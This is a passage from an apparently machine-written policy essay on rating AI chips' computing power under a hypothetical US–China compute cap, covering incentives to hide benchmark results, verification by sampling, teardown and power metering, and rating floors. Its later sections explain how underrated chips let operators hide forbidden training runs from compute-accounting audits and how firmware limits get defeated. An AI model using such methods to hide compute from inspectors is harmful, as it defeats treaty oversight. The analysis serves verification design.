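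A maximum-tested rule is a harsher ratchet than this one because a chip's record result stays in its rating permanently, while the manager's good year affects only the next year's target. If the factory's target were its highest output ever, one extra unit would bring a gain of $10 but cost $10 in every later year. Over five years, perhaps the working life of a chip, those losses would have a present value of about $38.

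*Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) models a planner who doesn't know whether a factory is highly productive. The factory's managers choose its output in one period, and the planner then sets new terms for the next. Managers of a productive factory have a reason to make it look unproductive, because they know the planner will use what the first period reveals. The economists emphasized that planners usually don't commit in advance to how they will revise their targets. In the model, the planner can benefit from offering first-period terms that would be too generous if there were no second period, so that managers of a productive factory reveal that it is productive.

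An AI agreement could likewise reward disclosure, for example by counting only half of any improvement that an owner reports. The rating of the chip in the example would then rise from 10 to 11.25. Its owner could keep about 88,900 chips delivering 1.11 million units, a gain of 11 percent. An owner who hid the result would still gain 25 percent, so the discount would encourage disclosure only if owners thought they might be caught.

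A promise never to use new results would remove the problem, but it might not be believable. Laffont and Tirole (1988) point out that people in private organizations are also often free to use information that others reveal to them. Rival governments have at least as much freedom, since either can demand new terms or leave the agreement.

One important difference from factories is that a chip's owner loses less by holding back than a manager does. A manager who wants an easy target has to produce less, wasting capacity and giving up this year's bonus, while a chip's owner can run the chip at full speed without reporting it.

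### The supercomputers China didn't submit

The TOP500 list, published twice a year since 1993, ranks supercomputers by how fast they solve a large set of equations using 64-bit arithmetic. Operators choose whether to submit a result, and China's choices are probably the best real-world evidence of what a government does when a fast result could bring a penalty.

In 2019, the South China Morning Post's *China 'has decided not to fan the flames on supercomputing rivalry'* cited people familiar with the matter as saying that China had kept its newest machines out of a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers to avoid inflaming trade tensions. The machines could do more than 200,000 trillion operations per second, while the top-ranked American system had managed 148,600 trillion. The United States still put five Chinese supercomputer developers on its trade blacklist within days of the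 ranking's publication.

The bigger case came two years later, in March 2021, when two Chinese machines passed one exaflop, or a million trillion operations per second, according to the trade publication The Next Platform. No machine on the list had reached that speed. China did not submit either machine to the list, and in April the US government restricted the laboratories and suppliers behind them. Data Center Dynamics' *China publishes list of its most powerful supercomputers* gives estimates of 1.05 exaflops for one machine, OceanLight, and 1.3 for the other, Tianhe-3.

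The Next Platform could not confirm a single reason for the silence. Its sources mentioned the trade war, the likelihood that a new American machine would soon take the top place, and a wish to make the list worthless by leaving it. Later accounts focus on sanctions. In 2022 a Chinese scientist told the South China Morning Post (*China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*) that submissions had "halted indefinitely" because of trade frictions. Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the list, told the Wall Street Journal in 2024 that Beijing feared tougher American action if it boasted, according to Asia Financial. insideHPC's *Trying to Read China's New Top 100 Supercomputing List* (2025) calls this the consensus theory. The evidence comes mostly from anonymous sources and foreigners, but the accounts agree quite well.

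This looks a lot like what the simple model predicts. The engineers built the machines, ran the benchmark and kept the scores secret. They described the machines in papers submitted for a supercomputing prize, which gave them scientific credit without an official ranking. But a reporter had the approximate results within months.

China then changed course, and TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) announced in June that LineShine, a previously unlisted machine in Shenzhen, had taken first place with 2.198 exaflops, about 80 percent of its theoretical peak. It kept the top spot in November, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026), although China had only 18 systems on the list, down from 173 in 2022.

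Addison Snell, a supercomputing analyst quoted in Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026), was surprised that China submitted the machine, though not that it came first. China most likely submitted it for prestige. Global Times' *Chinese supercomputer returns to the world’s top spot, sending multiple signals* (2026), an editorial in a Communist Party newspaper, celebrated a machine built without American chips. A country that makes its own parts also has less to fear from further sanctions.

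We can learn little about accelerators from LineShine because it uses only general-purpose processors. It came fourth in a test closer to AI work. Reuters also notes that most American cloud companies don't submit their AI machines, and those companies aren't at risk of sanctions. A missing result may just mean that the operator preferred to use the machine for other work.

### Chips designed to fit thresholds

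Chipmakers can also respond by changing the chip itself, as happened under American export controls. The 2022 rules restricted chips partly by interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia designed chips for China around that limit, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Export Compliance Daily identifies them as the A800 and H800. American officials believed that such chips could train AI models almost as well as the restricted ones.

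In October 2023 the United States extended its restrictions to both chips by dropping the interconnect limit and adding one on performance density. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) described the density limit as a way to "preempt future workarounds".

Nvidia's next product for China was the H20, which its finance chief described in the *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) as designed specifically for that market. The H20 does 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 2,368. That is 1.3 percent below 2,400, the TPP at which a data centre chip with the H20's density of about 2.9 became subject to controls under the thresholds that CSET lists. But the H20 reads its memory at 4 terabytes per second, faster than the H100's 3.35, which makes it good at generating text.

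This strategy became expensive in April 2025, when the United States changed the rules again and began to require a licence for the H20. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments, and could not ship another $2.5 billion worth of chips that quarter (Nvidia, 2025).

Chinese designers did something similar to keep their access to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactured their chips. *Chinese AI chip firms downgrading designs to secure TSMC production, sources say* (Potkin, 2024) reported that some were deliberately designing less powerful processors. Two of them, MetaX and Enflame, had earlier advertised their chips as comparable to Nvidia's, according to Bloomberg Law's *China AI Chipmakers Downgrade Designs to Keep TSMC Access* (2024). CSET explains that manufacturers can't work out a chip's performance from the design files, so they depend mostly on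 what the customer tells them.

These makers slowed their chips because the limits applied to peak speeds, which a company can't easily hide while selling the chip. A cap on total computing power would have a milder effect because it sets no threshold for each chip to stay just below. A chip with a 1 percent higher rating uses 1 percent more of the allowance.

A cap would still encourage makers to improve features that the rating ignores, as Nvidia did with the H20's memory. They might also remove circuits that raise the rating more than they help customers, such as the B300's extra 4-bit circuits if most customers train in 16-bit formats.

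### Huawei publishes its figures

Huawei was for years the obvious example of a secretive Chinese chipmaker. According to TahawulTech's *Huawei details Global AI Computing Roadmap*, it first shared its long-term chip plans in a September 2025 speech, which also gave the Ascend 950's speeds.

Huawei did so again a year later. *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei had brought its next chips forward by several quarters and that one version of the Ascend 960 would have twice the expected 4-bit performance. Huawei's 2025 figure for the 960, 4,000 trillion operations per second, is therefore already out of date for that version.

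Huawei may want the publicity to attract programmers to its chips, or to convince Washington that export controls have failed. It doesn't seem to need the publicity to find buyers. Three days after reporting the roadmap, Shilov wrote in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026) that the company could not meet demand even at home.

Huawei's openness is evidence that a Chinese company won't always hide a fast chip. It is weaker evidence of what Huawei would do under a cap, because no agreement currently takes anything away from China when Huawei announces a higher number. The roadmaps give peak speeds, and a company could keep advertising those without disclosing how close its best software comes to them.

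### Ratings go out of date

Even without secrecy, a rating based on measurements at launch would soon be too low. For example, if programmers eventually reach 80 percent of the B300's 4-bit peak, its measured rating will rise 54 percent, from about 28,000 to 43,200.

The parties would have to decide when such improvements change the rating. Suppose a chip delivers 10 units at launch, 11 after a year and 12.5 after two, and everyone knows it. The table shows what an owner at the cap of 1,000,000 could have under three schedules.

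| Schedule | Chips allowed after one year | Actual computing power | Chips allowed after two years | Actual computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous revision | 90,909 | 1,000,000 | 80,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Review every two years | 100,000 | 1,100,000 | 80,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Frozen at launch | 100,000 | 1,100,000 | 100,000 | 1,250,000 |

Continuous revision keeps the count accurate but creates the strongest reason to hide results, because every published improvement immediately reduces the number of chips the owner can keep. It would also give the United States and China a reason to optimize each other's hardware. If an American programmer released faster code for Huawei's chips, China would have to retire some of them, and a Chinese programmer could force the United States to do the same.

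With fixed review dates, owners know when they may have to retire chips and can plan for it. But a result published the day after a review gives its owner two years of uncounted computing power, so engineers would tend to save their improvements until then. In the example, the real total would also rise gradually to 1,250,000 just before the review.

If the rating is frozen at launch and owners believe it will stay frozen, they have no reason to hide later improvements, which is consistent with the ratchet literature. But they do have a reason to launch with poor software and fix it afterwards. SALT II left less room for this tactic with new missiles because it counted a series of early flights before fixing their limit. A chip agreement could similarly count every result from the first year or two before freezing the rating.

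A frozen rating also loosens the cap over time. If both sides' software improved equally, neither would gain an advantage, though both would have more computing power than the agreement intended. But Chinese software has more room for improvement, so a rating frozen early would probably favour China.

Freezing a rating works better when the rating is based on the chip's design peak. Better code can bring a chip closer to its peak in a given format but not beyond it, so an owner gains nothing by launching with bad software. The drawback is that this rating, like any peak rating, overcounts.

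### Open sellers and state-directed makers

The rule would mainly burden makers whose chips are easy to buy or rent. Nvidia couldn't keep the H100's rating low, because any customer could publish a faster result. But a government that makes chips for its own laboratories controls who uses them and can order staff not to disclose test results.

For the chip in the first example, an apparently equal limit would leave the open seller's country with 80,000 chips and the state-directed maker's country with 100,000 equally fast ones.

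Competition probably widens the difference. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) ran laboratory experiments in which people played firms and workers. Workers held back output to avoid higher requirements or lower pay, but they almost stopped doing so when there was competition, whichever side the market favoured. The experiments involved workers rather than chips, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a seller who could lose customers to a rival would find it hard to stay quiet about a chip's capability, while a maker with a guaranteed buyer would not.

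This could help or hurt both American and Chinese companies. Huawei, MetaX and Moore Threads have commercial reasons to publish code for their chips. Google uses many of its TPUs in its own data centres, and a large AI company can write faster code for Nvidia's chips without releasing it. The agreement would then rate those chips by the best public code, which may be slower.

China also has little reason to hide test results under a cap it can't reach, such as the one in the earlier comparison of B300s and Ascend 950s. For the next few years, the United States would probably be closer to its limit, so it would gain more from hiding a result, though Nvidia's results would be harder to keep secret.

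## How could a rival check a chip's rating?

If owners have reasons to hide fast results, a rival can't rely on what they publish. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that a chip's designer might state false specifications and could be working with the chip's owner, especially if both are in the same country. The rival would need to test the chips, open some of them, or estimate their speed from the power they use.

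### Testing chips drawn from stock

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes an agreement in which each state declares the location, technical specifications and unique identifier of its advanced AI chips. For a joint test, inspectors could pick identifiers at random from these declarations, seal those chips and take them to a laboratory that both sides had examined. There they would run agreed matrix multiplications in every numerical format, with the power limit, cooling and input data fixed in advance.

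The inspectors would need a few of the owner's chips for a few days, but no access to its models or data. The test would reveal the chip's speed and power use, which companies that sell chips mostly publish anyway.

The test program is the harder problem, because the owner's fastest code may be a trade secret, and an owner who wants a low rating has no reason to bring it. Inspectors could write their own program, but to make it fast they would need the chip's programming manual, which a government that makes chips only for itself might keep secret. A dishonest maker could also design a chip to slow down when it runs a known test. A joint test therefore shows that a chip can reach a certain speed, but the chip may be faster.

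Random selection matters because chips of the same model differ. *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (Sinha, Guliani and colleagues, 2022) measured more than 90 percent of the GPUs in five large computing centres. Performance varied by 8 percent on average and by up to 22 percent, even among GPUs of the same model in the same centre. A few were up to 1.5 times slower than the median.

*AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025) reports that these differences stay the same over time, so an owner could learn which of its chips are slow and offer those for testing. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) found a similar pattern in newer Nvidia chips. Results from a single GPU varied by less than 5 percent, but GPUs of the same model differed noticeably from one another.

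This variation is awkward for a rule that takes the highest result, because testing more chips will usually turn up a faster one. Suppose the median chip of a type reaches 700 trillion operations per second and the fastest in the sample reaches 770. Rating the type at 770 would overstate the total capacity of an owner's 100,000 chips by about 10 percent. The sample median would give a more accurate total, if the inspectors had run each chip at its fastest settings.

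Sampling can also reveal a faster version hidden among ordinary chips. If one chip in ten is faster, a random sample of 29 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one. If only one in a hundred is faster, the inspectors need a sample of about 300 for the same chance.

### Opening the chip

Physical examination gives an upper limit, which a joint test can't. A chip can't do more arithmetic than its circuits allow, so its physical ceiling is:

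ceiling = 2 × number of multiply-accumulate units × clock speed

A hypothetical chip has 500,000 units that run at 1 gigahertz, or a billion ticks per second. Its ceiling is 2 × 500,000 × 1 billion = 1,000 trillion operations per second.

To count the units, engineers strip the chip one layer at a time, scan each layer with an electron microscope, and work out the circuits from the images. The semiconductor industry already does this to investigate faults and settle intellectual property disputes. Modern chips have up to 100 layers, but laboratories can speed up the job by scanning only certain parts or, at extra cost, by working in parallel. The arithmetic circuits also repeat, so an examiner could count the 2,048 16-bit units in one processor block of an H100 and multiply by the 132 active blocks.

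The images don't show how fast the clock can run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests measuring the clock through the chip's electromagnetic emissions, but that gives only its speed during the measurement. If the invented chip could run at 1.2 gigahertz, its ceiling would be 1,200 trillion. The parties would have to agree on how to find the fastest usable clock, for example by raising the power and cooling on sample chips until they make errors. The examiners would also have to determine whether each unit can split to handle shorter numbers, because every format has its own ceiling.

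Opening chips destroys a few specimens and exposes much more than a speed test does. A full set of images would help a competitor copy the design. The owner could insist on supervising the work, limiting it to the arithmetic blocks, and releasing only the agreed counts. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading AI chip designs, which may make disclosure less harmful than it seems. The owner has little to protect if the chip is on the open market, since a rival can buy one and open it. The inspection right matters most for chips that a government makes for its own use.

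A rival with no samples to open could compare a new chip with known ones, but public information may not be good enough. Three 2026 papers give different 16-bit or general peak speeds for Huawei's Ascend 910B, the chip before the 910C. *NeutronSparse* puts it at 280 trillion operations per second, *AscSpMM* at 313 trillion for a version called the 910B3, and *Adaptive Matrix Multiplication for Dynamic Shapes on Ascend NPUs* at 376 trillion for a chip with 24 cores.

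The highest figure is 34 percent above the lowest, but all three may be right. With 20 cores instead of 24, the fastest version would reach 376 × 20 ÷ 24 = 313 trillion, the same as the 910B3's figure. Huawei probably sells several versions with different numbers of active cores or different clock speeds. A rival would have to open samples of each version, and an agreement would have to specify whether the versions count as one type.

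### Power and cooling

A rival can gather some evidence from a distance. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, largely by their cooling equipment. Electricity records can reveal smaller sites, and with the owner's consent inspectors could put meters on individual servers. A rival can learn almost nothing about a chip's design from power data, although a detailed record over time may show what kind of work the chip does.

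Power draw is a crude measure of computing speed. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that 16 H100s in ordinary servers draw about 26 kilowatts, including cooling. Two of Nvidia's newer liquid-cooled servers provide the same computing power for about 15 kilowatts. A 10-megawatt site could hold about 6,200 H100s, or newer servers equivalent to about 10,700 H100s. Even a rival who knew that the site held only H100s could estimate anywhere from 4,800 to 7,700 of them, because cooling adds 30 to 110 percent to the servers' own consumption.

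A meter on each chip would remove the uncertainty about cooling, but the energy per operation also varies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured this energy on an Nvidia A100 in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* An operation used 19.5 trillionths of a joule in the most demanding 32-bit test and 0.786 trillionths when the chip multiplied 8-bit zeros, so the same energy could power about 25 times as many operations. Among 16-bit tests, the energy per operation varied by a factor of two, depending mainly on the numbers in the matrices.

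Power data can reveal an implausible rating, though it can't determine the correct one. An H100 can perform up to 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and draw up to 700 watts. If a rival declared that a chip made with similar technology drew 700 watts but performed at most 400 trillion of these operations per second, inspectors would have good reason to open it.

China already makes some of these checks on its own data centres. According to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), operators report their capacity every quarter, inspectors visit at least a tenth of machine rooms at random, and provincial officials check electricity meters. The government rates every chip by its theoretical peak performance in 32-bit arithmetic. This suggests that a large inspection programme is practical, but Chinese officials are checking operators under their own government's authority,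 whereas an agreement with the United States would have to let foreigners do the checking.

### A floor under the rating

The joint test gives a figure that may be too low, and the physical ceiling gives one that may be too high. An agreement could combine them as START I's 40 percent rule did for missiles:

rating = the larger of (highest demonstrated speed) and (80 percent of the ceiling)

The hypothetical chip counts as 800 trillion operations per second even if its owner has demonstrated only 600, but if somebody demonstrates 850, it counts as 850.

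The floor removes most of the benefit of hiding test results. An owner who knows that a chip can reach 780 gains nothing by admitting to only 600, because the rating is 800 either way. An owner whose chips reached 1,000 could exceed the cap by at most 25 percent, because 1,000 is 25 percent more than 800. In practice the excess would be smaller, since chips rarely come within 10 percent of their ceilings.

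A floor would also correct low ratings on new chips. Published tests of the B300 have reached only about half of its 4-bit peak. If that peak is close to the physical ceiling, an 80 percent floor would raise the chip's 4-bit rating from about 7,000 trillion to 10,800 trillion without waiting for programmers to improve the code.

The rule might lead makers to build chips with fewer arithmetic units and more memory, because units that sit idle for lack of memory bandwidth would still use up part of the allowance. The formula would need revising for any chip that does its arithmetic without ordinary multiply-accumulate units.

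### What percentage would be fair?

An H100 has reached 80 percent of its 16-bit peak in matrix multiplication, so an 80 percent floor would barely affect its rating. The floor would affect AMD's MI300X much more. AMD advertises 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) cites an independent test in which the chip reached only about 620 trillion, or 47 percent, and attributes the gap to immature software. With an 80 percent floor, the chip would be rated at 1,046 trillion.

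The next table shows the trade-off. The middle column shows the most an owner could exceed the cap by hiding results, if its chips could reach their ceilings. The last column shows how far the MI300X's rating would exceed its speed in that test, if the advertised peak is the ceiling.

| Floor, as a share of the ceiling | Largest possible excess over the cap | Overstatement of the MI300X |
|---|---|---|
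| 50% | 100% | 5% |
| 70% | 43% | 48% |
| 80% | 25% | 69% |
| 90% | 11% | 90% |

At 80 percent, an owner who filled the cap with MI300Xs would get 41 percent less computing power than the cap allowed, while an owner of H100s would get nearly the full amount. Buyers under the cap would then have another reason to prefer Nvidia. AMD's software may well have improved since the test, but any new chipmaker would start with the same disadvantage.

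Huawei might lose less than one would expect, since its engineers reached about 80 percent of the 910C's 8-bit peak in matrix tests. Huawei's chips fall much further short of their peak in full training runs, which also depend on communication between chips, so a floor based on training speed would hurt Chinese owners more.

Makers' own measurements could help separate weak software from physical limits. *Posts by Evan Masters* describes three figures that AMD uses for its chips. Peak is the theoretical speed. Maximum achievable is the highest speed the chip sustains across a range of matrix sizes, and typical attained is its average speed over a set of sizes fixed before the test. The maximum achievable speed is closest to what a maximum-tested rule would use. It depends on both how efficient the software is and how far the chip has to slow its clock under load.

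Suppose the invented chip has to slow from 1 gigahertz to 0.85 when all its units are busy. Even perfect code could sustain only 850 trillion operations per second. If the current code keeps 80 percent of the units busy, the chip reaches 680. A rating floor of 90 percent of the sustained ceiling, or 765, would count improvements that the owner's engineers could make to the software, but not a clock speed that the chip can't maintain. The inspectors would have to measure the sustained clock at the highest power the hardware could safely take. Otherwise, an owner could lower the rating by choosing a lower power limit.

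The parties could also start the floor low and raise it, perhaps from 60 percent at launch to 80 percent two years later. This would give new makers time to write better software, but experienced makers could use that time to hide results. A separate percentage for each maker would be more accurate, but it would reward makers for keeping their best code secret. If preventing cheating matters most, a single percentage based on the best software seems better, though it would disadvantage owners of chips like the MI300X. The parties would need to review the percentage, because Masters reports that the gap between peak and achievable speed has widened on recent hardware.

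### What an underrated chip can hide

A low rating does more than let an owner keep too many chips. It also weakens attempts to check what those chips are doing.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a method called compute accounting. A data centre keeps a record of its work, inspectors verify a part of it, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives one way to do the sum:

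chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilization)

If the accepted peak speed is too low, the formula assigns too many hours to the declared work. Suppose a site has 10,000 of the invented chips, which can reach 800 trillion operations per second, but the inspectors accept the demonstrated figure of 600. All the declared work runs at half of peak, so the inspectors expect each chip to perform 300 trillion operations per second, but it actually performs 400 trillion.

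Over 30 days, the site has 7.2 million chip-hours. The operator declares 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations of permitted work, which would fill the whole month at the expected speed. At the true speed, the work takes only 5.4 million chip-hours. The other 1.8 million are enough for 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, more than twice the limit on training runs in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. In general, the share of hours that an operator can hide this way is:

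hidden share = 1 − (rating ÷ true speed)

Here that is 1 − 600 ÷ 800, or a quarter.

Audits of cloud customers have the same weakness. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) calculates a customer's computing as peak speed × utilization × active seconds × number of chips. A customer who uses 1,000 of these chips at half of peak for 30 days appears to have done 7.8 × 10²³ operations, below a limit of 10²⁴. With the correct peak, the total is 1.04 × 10²⁴, just above the limit.

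Power meters wouldn't fully solve the problem. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much hidden work an operator could add without making a site's energy use look suspicious. In the theoretical worst case, even if inspectors could confirm the amount and format of the declared work, they could not use energy data to rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's 16-bit capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because the hidden work might use a faster 8-bit format. In real tests, the researchers hid up to 41 percent. Several further restrictions reduced the worst case to 5.9 percent, but some of them depend on monitoring methods that nobody can yet deploy.

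Their calculation also limits hidden work to the time that declared work leaves free, so a rating that is too low understates how much hidden work is possible. If declared work averages 540 trillion operations per second on a chip rated at 600, the chip appears to have room for only 60 trillion more, but if its true capacity is 800, it has room for 260 trillion. Kimpson and colleagues avoided this error by assuming that a cheater could reach Nvidia's published peaks. If they had used the lower speeds their own programs reached, the worst case would have been 91 percent instead of 116.

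Too high a rating causes false alarms. If inspectors assumed that the invented chip could reach its ceiling of 1,000, an honest operator who had kept every chip busy at 400 trillion operations per second couldn't account for a fifth of its chip-hours. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes using a realistic estimate of the best achievable speed and helping honest operators reach it. An agreement could therefore use separate figures for the cap and for audits, as long as the audit figure doesn't depend on what the owner chose to demonstrate.

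### Chips limited on purpose

Some chips are slow because their makers limited them, as Nvidia did to fit export thresholds. An agreement could also include such limits. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for international AI agreements, and two included restrictions on a chip's speed or numerical precision. An owner of limited chips would want a lower rating, and the rival would ask how easily the owner could remove the limit.

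A maker can permanently disable circuits at the factory, for example by cutting their connections or burning out fuses. Counting the 12 processor blocks that Nvidia disables on each H100 would raise the chip's ceiling by 9 percent. If inspectors open samples and confirm that the disabled blocks can't be reconnected, they have no good reason to count them. They would need to look closely, because a block switched off in software looks the same as a permanently disabled one in most of the chip's layers.

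A maker can also leave parts out. An Ascend 910C with only one of its two pieces of silicon would have half the maximum performance. The owner would need something close to a chip packaging factory to add the missing piece.

A lack of memory is a less reliable limit. Parshall considers a state that removes high-capacity memory chips from other devices and solders them onto its AI boards. This would be slow but practical for a government that wanted a few thousand better chips. The added memory would not change a rating based on arithmetic, but it would matter if the agreement also limited memory.

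Limits set by firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, are the easiest to reverse. In 2021 Nvidia began selling gaming cards with a limit that roughly halved their speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, so that miners would leave more cards for gamers. Nvidia wanted the limit to hold, but by the following year outsiders with far fewer resources than a government had defeated the limit.

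Some makers store part of the firmware in memory that nobody can rewrite electronically. A limit stored there would be harder to remove, but if someone found a way around it, the maker couldn't fix the flaw on chips it had already sold.

Ordinary settings can fail even when nobody attacks them. *AI Application Benchmarking* (2026) reports that power limits below 400 watts did not hold reliably on AMD's MI300X. If an agreement had given those chips a lower rating because of such a limit, the rating would have been wrong even if the owner was honest.

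More secure limits may become possible. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes proposals for a tamper-proof enclosure containing a second processor that monitors everything entering and leaving the AI chip. Such a device could count operations and stop the chip at a preset total. Nobody has yet shown how much it would slow the chip down.

### What the buyer could attain

American export officials faced a similar question about computers in the 1990s. Makers had begun to sell machines in cabinets with room for extra processors. A foreign buyer could import a small version below the control threshold, then buy more processors separately and install them. In the late 1990s Seymour Goodman and colleagues, who advised the US government on these controls, proposed rating a computer by the performance of the largest version its buyer could assemble without the maker's help.

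Suppose a computer comes with four processors in a cabinet that holds sixteen. If the buyer can plug in another twelve, it counts as a sixteen-processor machine. If adding them requires the maker's engineers and special parts, it counts as a four-processor machine, because the maker can refuse to help.

The same principle is a sensible way to treat limited AI chips, but "without the maker's help" means less in an agreement between governments, because a government can order its own chipmakers to help. The United States could order Nvidia to remove a firmware limit from chips in American data centres, and China could do the same with Huawei. A single software update might double the speed of every limited chip in the country within days. China could not order Nvidia to unlock chips in Chinese data centres, so the limit would be more meaningful there. It would still have to withstand a government's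 attempts to break it, and the mining limit is not an encouraging precedent.

It is therefore reasonable to give a chip a lower rating if its maker has physically destroyed some of its circuits or if pieces of silicon are missing, once inspectors have confirmed the change on a random sample. START I similarly required owners to destroy a missile's old platform before claiming some of the larger reductions in its warhead count. Removable memory should count as present if the owner could replace it faster than the rival could respond. Chips limited only by firmware or power settings should keep their full rating, at least until someone builds a lock that survives a serious government attempt to open it.
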